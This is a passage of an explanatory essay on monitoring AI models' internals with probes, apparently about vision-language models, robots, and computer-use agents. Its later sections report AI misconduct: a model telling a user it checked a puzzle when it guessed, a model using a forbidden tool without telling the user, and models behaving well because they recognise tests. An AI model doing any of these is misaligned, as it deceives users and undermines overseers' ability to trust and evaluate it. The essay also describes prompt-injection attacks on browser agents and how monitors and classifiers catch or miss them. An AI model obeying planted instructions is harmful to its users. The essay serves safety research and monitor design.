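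corrected overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

Corrected for chance, the circuits' overlap averaged 18 per cent. It was close to zero at the positions that held the picture or the list, 12 per cent at the words of the question, and 38 per cent at the final position. The correction subtracts the overlap between random circuits of the same size, then divides by the largest value that difference could take. For example, if two circuits overlap by 28 per cent and random ones by 10 per cent, the corrected overlap is 0.18/0.90, or 20 per cent.

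The text and image circuits can do the same thing despite low overlap, since two different attention heads can add the same vector. The researchers tested this by exchanging parts of the circuits. Performance hardly changed when they exchanged the components at the question or the final position, but it fell to the level of random components when they exchanged those that process the list or the picture.

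This explains how Anthropic's shared features can exist alongside separate circuits. An SAE detects a direction in the activations, whichever components produced it. A text probe also reads a direction, so it might work on images at the final position, but it is more likely to fail at the image tokens. A safeguard that depends on particular heads or neurons is less likely to work for both text and images, because mostly different components matter for each.

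The researchers also found that visual tokens resemble the matching text only in later layers, after the model has already used them to process the question. They therefore ran each picture through the model twice. On the second run, they copied the visual tokens' later-layer activations from the first run into an earlier layer, so that the model could use the more text-like version sooner. Accuracy on pictures rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text.

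The gains varied a lot. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points at judging mood, but Qwen2-VL improved by only 0.3 at recalling facts. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which tends to overstate a method's benefit. When they did the same with text as a control, the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The method still leaves two thirds of the gap unexplained. None of the five tasks involves anything harmful.

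### Whether refusal is shared

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten open VLMs, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, for neurons that make a model refuse. Four of the models were multimodal from the start, according to their developers.

To narrow about a million neurons to around 2,000 candidates, the researchers first trained probes to distinguish harmful requests the model had refused from harmless ones it had answered. They then replaced each candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the model became to begin a refusal. They kept a neuron if its effect clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, they silenced the neurons they had found and repeated the search twice.

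Searches using harmful text found between 48 and 130 neurons linked to refusal in each model, while searches using harmful pictures and a neutral question found between zero and nine. Silencing the image neurons lowered refusals by a median of 17 percentage points on pictures like those used in the search. On new pictures, it changed refusals by less than 4 points in seven of the eight models that had image neurons. These neurons probably responded to superficial properties of the original pictures, more than four fifths of which came from one source.

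Refusal may still be partly shared, because silencing the text neurons also lowered refusals for pictures. Refusals fell by an average of 43 percentage points for harmful written requests and 20 points for harmful pictures with a neutral question. The table gives the refusal rates for six of the models before and after silencing. The figures for written requests are averages over eight conditions, such as no picture, a blank picture and a harmful picture.

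| Model | Harmful written request (%) | Harmful picture, neutral question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85 → 13 | 62 → 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98 → 87 | 89 → 75 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97 → 70 | 89 → 63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 90 | 93 → 61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98 → 72 | 89 → 63 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 73 → 8 | 10 → 11 |

In the two largest models, silencing neurons found with text reduced refusals of pictures and text by almost the same amount. In Qwen3.5-9B, it reduced refusals of pictures much more than refusals of text. GLM is an exception, but it refused so few pictures that there was little to reduce. So in most of these models, refusing pictures depends partly on the same neurons as refusing text.

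Oddly, the search with pictures did not find more of these neurons. A likely reason is that it tested one neuron at a time, so it could miss a group whose members each contribute a little. Li and colleagues call visual safety "diffuse", meaning that it isn't concentrated in a few neurons.

They support this with a second analysis, in which they looked for the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs and removed different numbers of them from the activations. They conclude that about five directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell in Qwen2.5-VL when the researchers removed these directions, and when they removed random ones instead.

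| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Pictures | Pictures, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

These numbers hardly support the conclusion. For text, the effect of removing the directions never exceeds that of removing random ones by more than 5 points, which is too small to show how many directions matter. For images, removing a single direction lowers refusals by 25 points more than removing a random one, and removing 50 raises that difference only to 28. That looks more like one important direction plus general damage than a signal spread over 50. In the four models where the effect on images could be measured, it did grow by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions, but those figures don't subtract the effect of removing random directions.

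A single strong direction would help anyone training a probe on pictures. Whether a probe trained on text would also work on pictures depends on how similar the text and picture directions are. The main analysis compares the number of directions but not their orientation.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) seems to contradict the neuron counts. It reports that 70 to 80 per cent of safety neurons within a language are the same for image and text risks, and that neurons identified with one kind of risk partly work for the other. But the two papers select neurons differently, and overlap depends heavily on how many neurons are on each list. Two random lists that each contained half of a model's neurons would have about half their neurons in common. Both papers are compatible with partial sharing, and neither suggests that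 a text safeguard will work on images without adjustment.

### Words in pictures

Li and colleagues also compared pictures that show something harmful with pictures of harmful words, using the same neutral question for both. The ten models refused between 10 and 93 per cent of the time when the picture showed something harmful, and between 62 and 100 per cent of the time when it contained harmful words. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rates were 58 and 89 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that reading the words activates the safety mechanism for text.

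This would favour the redundancy argument for agents that work on a computer screen, because much of what they see is writing. But the models may instead have refused the written words more often because the intention was clearer. A person can state exactly what they want in writing, while a photograph of a knife could accompany many requests, most of them harmless.

When a harmful picture came with a harmless question, nine of the ten models refused less than 26 per cent of the time. Answering isn't necessarily a failure, since someone may have a good reason to ask what a picture of a weapon shows.

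### Recognition without refusal

A model can recognise a danger and still not refuse. Li and colleagues trained their probes on whether the model refused, so that the probes would not simply detect pictures of weapons. A company that wants to be warned of dangerous inputs may prefer a probe that detects the weapon even when the model is about to comply. The small number of image neurons for refusal is therefore weak evidence about whether such a probe would work. Anthropic's backdoor feature is closer to what the company needs, because it concerns recognition rather than refusal.

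Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found a related separation in the opposite case, where a model declines harmless questions about pictures. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision 2,000 questions from each of three collections, once normally and once with an instruction to abstain whenever the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL never abstained without the instruction, but did so on 28 to 56 per cent of questions with it. LLaVA abstained on 3 to 13 per cent. The paper's table labels these numbers as percentages (0.03 to 0.56), but 0.03 per cent of 2,000 questions is less than one question, so they must be fractions.

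The researchers tested whether the models still used the picture when they abstained by corrupting it and measuring the change in the score of the answer's first word. Corrupting the picture still changed the score. They take this to mean that the models can still see the answer but decline to give it. The measurement doesn't quite show this, because the first word of an abstention might be "Sorry", and a picture can affect the score for "Sorry" without the model having worked out the answer. Their interventions provide better evidence, since suppressing a refusal direction restored answers based on the picture.

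The models differed in how clearly their activations separated abstaining from answering. The two were far apart in Qwen3-VL, less so in LLaVA, and largely overlapping in Phi-3-Vision. A refusal probe that works well on one VLM may therefore work badly on another, even when it doesn't have to transfer from text to images. Gupta and Chakraborty did not test harmful requests, so their results do not show whether a model that complies with one has recognised the harm.

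### A probe that misses the same harm in a picture

Suppose a company has a text probe that raises an alarm when its score is above 0. A harmful request scores +3 when typed but −1 when given to the model as a picture. The probe misses the second version, although the model may represent the harm as clearly in both.

Let h be the activations, w the probe's weights and b a constant. If turning the text into a picture adds a vector d to the activations, a linear probe's score becomes

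w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

Here w · d is −4. If d is the same for all pictures, every score falls by 4 and the order of the scores does not change. The features that activated on almost any picture in Claude 3 Sonnet could plausibly cause such a shift.

The company can measure the shift by giving the model, for example, 200 messages, each as typed text and as a picture of the same words, and averaging the difference in score. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√200, or about 0.14, which is precise enough. The company can then add 4 to the score of every picture or, equivalently, lower the threshold for pictures to −4.

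It would be convenient to do this with harmless messages alone, but harmful and harmless inputs may shift by different amounts. Suppose that harmless typed messages score −3 on average, and that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. With typed text, the probe then misses about 2 per cent of harmful messages and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of harmless ones. If harmful pictures average −1, the old threshold misses 75 per cent of them. How far a new threshold helps depends on the harmless pictures:

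| Average score of harmless pictures | Best threshold | Harmful pictures missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| −4 | −2.5 | 16 | 16 |
| −2 | −1.5 | 37 | 37 |

In the first row, both groups shift by −4, and the new threshold restores the original performance. In the second, the harmless messages shift by only −1, so a company that measured the shift on harmless messages alone would lower its threshold to −1 and miss half of the harmful pictures. In the last row, the two groups overlap so much that no threshold is good enough.

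The company could then try reading a later layer or the final position, where images and text seem to have more in common. It could also train a new probe on pictures. Real inputs often combine typed text with several pictures, and the shift at the final position may depend on the mixture. The company would therefore also have to measure the shift on realistic combinations.

### A test that a developer could publish

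A company that already runs a text probe on its frontier system could find out how much of its text protection extends to images. It would need 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects, each in four versions:

- typed text
- a picture of the same words
- a picture that conveys the same content with as few words as possible
- the typed text with an unrelated picture attached

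The last version shows whether the mere presence of a picture shifts the scores. The company should also ask the model to describe each picture, because a probe cannot detect anything the vision encoder did not pass on. It should separately report the pictures that the model misreads instead of dropping them.

For each kind of picture, it would then compare the text probe at its old threshold, the text probe with its threshold reset so that 1 per cent of harmless pictures raise an alarm, and a new probe trained on other pictures and set to the same false-alarm rate. The table shows three possible results, as percentages of harmful pictures caught.

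| Text probe, old threshold | Text probe, new threshold | Probe trained on pictures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93 | 95 | Text and pictures share a direction, but the scores have shifted |
| 25 | 45 | 94 | The model represents the harm in pictures along a different direction |
| 25 | 45 | 48 | The information is missing, or a linear probe cannot read it |

The first result would support the redundancy argument, because 500 pictures are too few to distinguish reliably between 93 and 95 per cent. The second would show that the company needs training data from images, but perhaps not much research. Vision researchers would need to explain the third, starting with whether the encoder or the language model loses the information.

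The company should repeat the comparison at several depths and report each depth as a fraction of the network's total, so that others can compare the results with those from open models. It could publish the resulting percentages while keeping the probe and the harmful requests private. Outsiders could first run the same test on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 and predict the company's results. The results may well differ between kinds of picture. If the text probe caught nearly everything in pictures of words but little in photographs, the company could use its existing tools for screenshots of text and ask its vision researchers to work on photographs.

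## Which multimodal risks would need monitoring of internals

Even a probe that works on photographs is worth running only if simpler checks would miss something. The alternative is an outside checker, which may be a person, a set of rules or a second AI model. It examines what goes into a system, what comes out, and any reasoning the system writes down. A company has reason to monitor internals as well if at least one of these conditions holds:

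- The inputs and outputs look harmless to the outside checker although something is wrong.
- The system does the reasoning that matters in some form other than text.
- Outside checking is too slow or too expensive to do every time.

Under the third condition, internal monitoring is a way to save time or money, so the condition may stop applying as checkers get faster and cheaper. Whether the first condition holds depends on the checker. If a user attaches a photograph of a half-finished forged prescription and asks "Can you fill in the blanks?", a filter that reads only text will miss the problem, but a second VLM that also receives the photograph will probably catch it. Some risks that seem to need internal monitoring therefore need a better outside checker instead. Even when a condition does hold, internals may not help, for instance if the vision encoder has already lost the relevant detail.

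### Probes in commercial use

Google's case for monitoring Gemini's activations rests on the third condition. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway.

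The probes use one activation vector per token, taken from a layer in the middle of the network. The simplest is a linear probe that scores every token and raises an alarm if the prompt's average score passes a threshold. This method misses short harmful requests in long prompts. If 100 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt belong to a harmful request and score +5, while the rest score −1, the average is −0.94, close to the −1 of an entirely harmless prompt.

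One of the researchers' solutions, which they call MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token instead of the average:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the vector for token j after a small network has processed it, and each vₕ is a separate set of learned weights. With one set of weights, the prompt in the example would score +5. A single stray token could in principle set off such a probe. Another of the researchers' designs guards against this by averaging over every run of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Training ordinary probes on long prompts instead gave similar results but took more than ten times as much compute.

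They also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade allows prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to the language model. In one version, the language model read 8 per cent of the prompts, and the cascade made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best probes alone performed about as well as Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

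Google now runs probes of this kind in the public versions of Gemini. The researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one works. They also list nine kinds of test data, which differ in length, number of turns and style of attack, but none consists of images. The trouble with long inputs is still relevant to agents that work on a screen, because a planted sentence may cover only a dozen of the many thousands of tokens in a long series of screenshots.

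### How many alarms would be false

A probe that sounds accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe catches every harmful request but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million requests, it catches all 100 harmful ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, about 100 for each true one. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − p) / (cp)

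where p is the share of requests that are harmful, f is the false-alarm rate and c is the share of harmful requests that the probe catches. Catching more hardly helps, since c is already close to 1 in a good probe. To get down to one false alarm per true one, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01 per cent.

This is why a probe that uses little compute needs a second check. In the example, a language model doing that check would have to read about 10,100 flagged requests, or 1 per cent of the total. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an idea of what a second check can achieve. Claude Code is a programming agent, and auto mode replaces the user's approval of its actions with a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons in writing about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions,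 the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

If a second check on the flagged requests removed false alarms and lost true ones in the same proportions, about 470 false alarms and 89 true ones would remain, or roughly five to one. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. A company that closed people's accounts because of an alarm would need far fewer false alarms for each true one.

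Longer tasks are more likely to set off a false alarm. If an agent takes 200 screenshots during a harmless task, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 87 per cent.

### An image and a text that are harmful only together

A model shown a photograph of a stranger's house key and asked "How can I copy this?" should refuse. It should also refuse if shown a bottle of weedkiller and asked "How much of this can I put in her tea?" If the questions were swapped, both requests would be odd but harmless.

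A company that scores pictures and questions separately and adds the scores cannot classify all four pairs correctly. Suppose the key and weedkiller pictures score k and w, the copying and tea questions score c and t, and the alarm goes off when a pair's total exceeds a threshold θ. The harmful pairs require k + c > θ and w + t > θ, so the four scores together must exceed 2θ. But the harmless pairs require k + t < θ and w + c < θ, so the same four scores must total less than 2θ.

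An outside checker that receives the picture and the question together does not have this limitation, so this risk does not require monitoring internals, except perhaps to save money. A probe could make the same mistake if it read only the image tokens, because in a model like LLaVA they come before the question and carry no information about it. The probe would have to read the question tokens or later ones. The final position seems safest, since Salazar and colleagues found that models often send information about an object straight there from the image tokens.

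The case for a probe is stronger when the harmful combination builds up over a long session. An agent might see an office floor plan in its 12th screenshot and the guards' rota in its 90th, and receive a question about alarm wiring after its 180th. An outside checker would have to reread the whole history at every step, whereas a probe can use what the model has already combined. But if the model hasn't connected the floor plan with the question, the probe has nothing to detect, even though the answer may be just as useful to a burglar.

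### Instructions planted in web pages and screenshots

In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads while it works. An email might contain white text on a white background telling the agent to forward confidential messages to a stranger. In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported testing such attacks on its browser extension, giving an automated attacker 100 attempts per test environment. The attacks had a success rate of 8.0 per cent against the model alone and 1.4 per cent with the company's improved safeguards.

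The next model, Opus 4.6, did badly on a test in which it operated a graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. Those figures correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports its safety tests, describes a much stronger result. The company built 129 browser environments that were not used in the model's training, each containing an attack that the agent was certain to encounter in a screenshot or in the text of a page. The attacker had ten attempts at each environment. The table gives results for agents that reasoned in writing before acting.

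| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode (%) | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 0.08 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | 0 | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that the zero breach rate applies only with auto mode switched on. Mythos 5 also reached zero, although nearly 30 per cent of attempts succeeded against the model alone, so the safeguards must account for most of that result. Even if real attacks resemble the ones in the test, zero breaches in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 per cent.

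Auto mode has two layers. The first, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans web pages and other incoming material before the agent receives it, and adds a warning if the material looks like an attack. The second is the classifier, which approves or blocks actions. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so an instruction on a web page cannot influence it directly. The classifier can block an attempt to send passwords to an unknown address without knowing what prompted the attempt.

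The second layer is clearly an outside checker, and the first may be one too, despite its name. The first layer runs before the material reaches the agent, so it cannot be reading the agent's own activations during the task. It could still be a probe on another model's activations, but Anthropic's description doesn't make clear whether it is. The browser result is therefore not evidence that monitoring an agent's internals is necessary.

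Anthropic does not report how much each layer contributed in the browser test, but it tested the probes alone in two other settings. When Opus 4.8 was programming, where most of the planted material would have been text, the probes prevented 70 to 76 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. When it was operating a graphical interface, they prevented only 28 to 40 per cent. The gap was similar for Sonnet 5, at 55 to 71 per cent against 35 to 37, but for Mythos 5 the probes prevented a larger share of attacks in the graphical interface. The two tests used different attacks, and the second had only 14 scenarios. Still, the results for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 are what one would expect if the probes were worse at recognising an instruction on a screen than the same instruction in a file.

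Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test in the card.

Outside checks should be enough for most planted instructions, because both the instruction and the harmful action can be inspected. However, an attacker could alter an image in a way that affects only the agent's own vision encoder, so that another model would process it as an ordinary advertisement. The classifier would still block a suspicious action, but the planted instruction might be for one that looks authorised, such as choosing one hotel over another when the user has asked the agent to book a hotel. In that case, the agent's activations might be the only record that it had followed an instruction in the advertisement. A company could also rerun the task with the advertisement covered and see whether the choice changed,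 but this is too slow to do for every booking.

### Reasoning in pictures or hidden vectors

The clearest example of the second condition is a model that reasons without producing words or pictures. When a model works out how a shape will look after a quarter turn, it can describe the steps in words, or it can draw or crop a picture and examine it. An outside checker can examine the same picture. Some experimental models instead feed one of their own activation vectors back in as the next input, without turning it into a word or a picture. Nobody outside the company could read such reasoning, and an outside checker given access inside the company would get only a long list of numbers.

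Building a monitor for these vectors would be premature before checking that the model uses what they contain. Ten hidden vectors may help a model get more answers right only because the ten extra positions allow more computation, whatever the vectors contain. Suppose the model solves 80 per cent of rotation puzzles with the vectors and 55 per cent without them. Researchers could replace each vector with its average over many puzzles. If the model still solves 79 per cent, it needs the extra positions but not their contents, and there is nothing in them to monitor. If its score falls to 55 per cent, the model is using the contents.

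A stricter test would be to copy the vectors from a run on one puzzle into a run on another. If the model then usually gives the answer to the first puzzle, the vectors contain the solution or something close to it. The researchers could next train a probe to read a known property, such as the angle of rotation, and test it on shapes left out of its training data. The logit lens would probably reveal little, because training may never have tied these vectors to words.

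If a system's hidden vectors pass these tests, the company will need internal monitoring to follow its reasoning. The company can still use an outside checker to block a harmful action at the end, as auto mode does, but it loses the early warning that written reasoning can give, such as when an agent writes that it plans to delete the logs.

Written reasoning can also become harder to follow without any hidden vectors. Anthropic found less unfaithful reasoning in Opus 5 than before, but more illegible reasoning than in Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a section on ruling out encoded content, meaning messages hidden in the model's readable reasoning. Monitoring internals may therefore become more useful for text as well, and a method that works for text could be a starting point for monitoring hidden visual vectors.

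### Answers that misreport the picture

A VLM can describe a picture fluently and be wrong. A user who cannot check the picture, such as a blind person asking about a medicine label, has no way to tell. Many people assume that a model is more trustworthy when its attention focuses on the right part of the picture. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

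One study measured how spread out each model's attention was and how many separate regions it covered. Over 3,090 items, neither measure had a detectable correlation with whether the answer was right (−0.012 and 0.001), so a sharp attention map is not a sign that the answer is correct. A classifier trained on eleven attention features to predict correctness was right 52 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models do depend on their attention, since hiding the most attended 30 per cent of the picture lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

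A linear probe on the activations was much better than attention at telling right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the probe scored above 0.95 for two of the three models. The best score from attention, using all 32 layers, was 0.725.

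Part of the probe's success might come from a shortcut, detecting whether the model is about to say "yes". Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of them about objects that are present, and gets 150 wrong, 130 of them by saying "yes" when the object is absent. A probe that used only this shortcut would score 0.65. The actual probe scored 0.95, so it must have found something more. The test was small, however. If it used a held-out fifth of the 1,000 POPE questions, Qwen2-VL, which was right 87.4 per cent of the time, would have made only about 25 errors in it.

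The researchers also disabled the five neurons that the probe relied on most, which lowered LLaVA's accuracy at identifying objects by 8.3 points. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL lost at most 1 point, even when the researchers destroyed about half of the activation vector at the most informative layer. The researchers attribute this difference to early fusion in those two models. But both connect an image encoder to a language model already trained on text, as LLaVA does, so the cause is probably something else. Whatever the cause, a company could not assume that a handful of neurons would be enough to monitor its own model.

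An outside check exists here too, because a second VLM can look at the same picture. One can also ask the model several times. Mann and colleagues had each model answer ten times and recorded the share of runs that gave the most common answer. This share was the best predictor of correctness that needed no access to activations, with a correlation of 0.43, but it takes ten runs. The probe needs only one, so the third condition applies. The probe might also help when a second VLM would make the same mistake, though one would first have to show that it works on those pictures.

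A probe for wrong answers doesn't show whether the model failed to see something or saw it and reported something else. To find out, a company would need to read what the model perceived from its activations and compare this with its answer, as the study of blue bananas did for colour. Written reasoning sometimes reveals a mismatch too. During training, Opus 5 received a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat net into a cube. In its private reasoning, it wrote that it would go with B because the net was unclear, but it told the user that it had looked at the diagonals and found only one option that fitted. Anthropic found this by reviewing summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes, without looking at activations.

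Monitoring a model's internals is useful for ordinary misreports but rarely necessary. It becomes necessary if the model's written reasoning repeats the false report and nobody else can see the picture.

### Robots whose outputs are movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements for a robot. Most VLAs are VLMs with further training, so much of what researchers know about VLMs may apply to them. A VLA outputs a list of numbers, usually with no written reasoning, and an outside checker may have very little time before the robot moves. VLAs therefore meet the second and third conditions.

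In the 2025 study *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues asked whether such a model still uses concepts from language. Each feed-forward step in the network adds up a set of fixed vectors, and the input determines how much of each to include:

output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

where x is the input to the step, wᵢ is a fixed vector and fᵢ(x) is its strength. The researchers compared each wᵢ with the model's vocabulary, much as the logit lens does for activations, and grouped vectors that pointed to words such as "fast", "slow" or "up". They then set the strengths in a group to a fixed value while the robot worked.

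They tested this in simulation on OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, with ten runs of each of ten tasks. Strengthening the "fast" group made the arm move 28 per cent further on average than strengthening the "slow" group, although the effect ranged from almost nothing to large. For the "up" group, changing only the late layers worked nearly as well as changing all of them, and changing only the early layers did almost nothing. They also report steering a physical arm, using another model they had fine-tuned on demonstrations at various speeds and heights.

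The result shows that words inside the model have some influence on its movements, even though it has learned to produce only movements. It does not provide a safeguard, though, because controlling a robot's speed through a group of neurons is far less dependable than setting a simple limit in the motor controller.

In a newer study, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined whether robots controlled by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 follow their instructions at all. In both models, a VLM passes what it has extracted from the cameras and the instruction to a second network, the action expert. The action expert starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until they form a plan for the next stretch of movement. Wulff and Cangelosi took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, changed only the instruction, and measured how far the action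 expert's output moved away from the original demonstration. They also patched activations to find the layers where the instruction had its effect.

Both models reacted strongly when the instruction was missing and when it swapped left for right or up for down. They reacted much less when it used a more general word for something, such as "fruit" for "apple". These responses are desirable. But the models also reacted little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, which suggests that a robot told to pick up something absent may go ahead with a task it associates with the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi caution that they measured whether language affects the action, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

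Two of their findings would matter for designing a monitor. In GR00T, swapping a direction, such as left for right, had some of the largest effects on the action but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations, as measured by CKA. A monitor that looked for unusual activations in general might therefore miss the swap. The researchers also compared activation patching with an approximation that needs less compute and estimates all the effects at once from gradients. The approximation was reliable for GR00T but not for π0.5, so a company would have to check it on each model before using it to decide which layers to monitor.

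Neither study built or tested a monitor. Developers can discover that a robot ignores absent objects by changing the instruction and watching what it does, and a patching experiment adds only where in the network this happens. Limits on speed, force and location can deal with movements that are dangerous in themselves. They don't help when the movement is safe but the object is wrong, as when a robot pours bleach into a kettle instead of water. A second model watching the camera feed could detect the mistake, but perhaps only after the bleach was in the kettle. A probe that detected which object the robot was about to use could allow the arm to be stopped in time. Among risks of physical harm, this is the strongest case for monitoring internals.

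### Recognising a test from the look of a screen

A model may behave well because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. Unless its output mentions that it suspects a test, it will look harmless to anyone who checks only its outputs, so the first condition holds.

Models often say when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Opus 5 voiced suspicion less often than several earlier models, and Anthropic does not know why. But Anthropic's analyses of the model's internals found cases where Opus 5 was aware of a grader and did not say so, so a count of voiced suspicions can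 understate how often a model is aware of being tested.

In one such case, found by Anthropic's internal monitoring, an almost finished version of Opus 5 was told not to fetch web pages with curl, a command-line tool. It used curl anyway, after some written reasoning about why the rule did not apply, and did not tell the user. Anthropic then used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into descriptions in words. The descriptions suggested that the model was speculating about how a grader would view its actions, even though this was not a training environment, and that it regarded those actions as deceptive. Fluent descriptions can still be wrong, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. An outside checker could have caught the broken rule from the command itself, but not the possible speculation about a grader.

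This evidence concerns suspicion in general and does not show that models recognise a test from how a screen looks, though it would not be surprising if they did. A test computer may have an empty desktop, a clock stuck at midnight and a browser with no history, and the online shop used in the test may sell only six products. If a model used these cues, it could recognise the test even when the company had carefully made the instructions realistic.

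The company could find out by preparing 200 tasks, each in two versions with the same instructions and web pages. One version would run on a bare test desktop and the other on a desktop that looked as if somebody had used it for years. Researchers would record how often the model mentioned a test, how strongly its activations pointed in a direction associated with test recognition, and how it behaved. They could then copy the image tokens' activations from the used-looking desktop into a run on the bare one. If the sign of test recognition weakened, the screen's appearance would be part of the cause.

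If the model misbehaved in 14 tasks on the lived-in desktop and 2 on the bare one, the company would have its answer without any internal measurements. Serious misbehaviour is probably much rarer. If it occurred once in 10,000 tasks on the lived-in desktop and never on the bare one, 200 pairs would almost certainly show no difference in behaviour. Activations can be measured in every run, so 200 pairs could show a consistent difference in activations between the two desktops even if the model never misbehaved.
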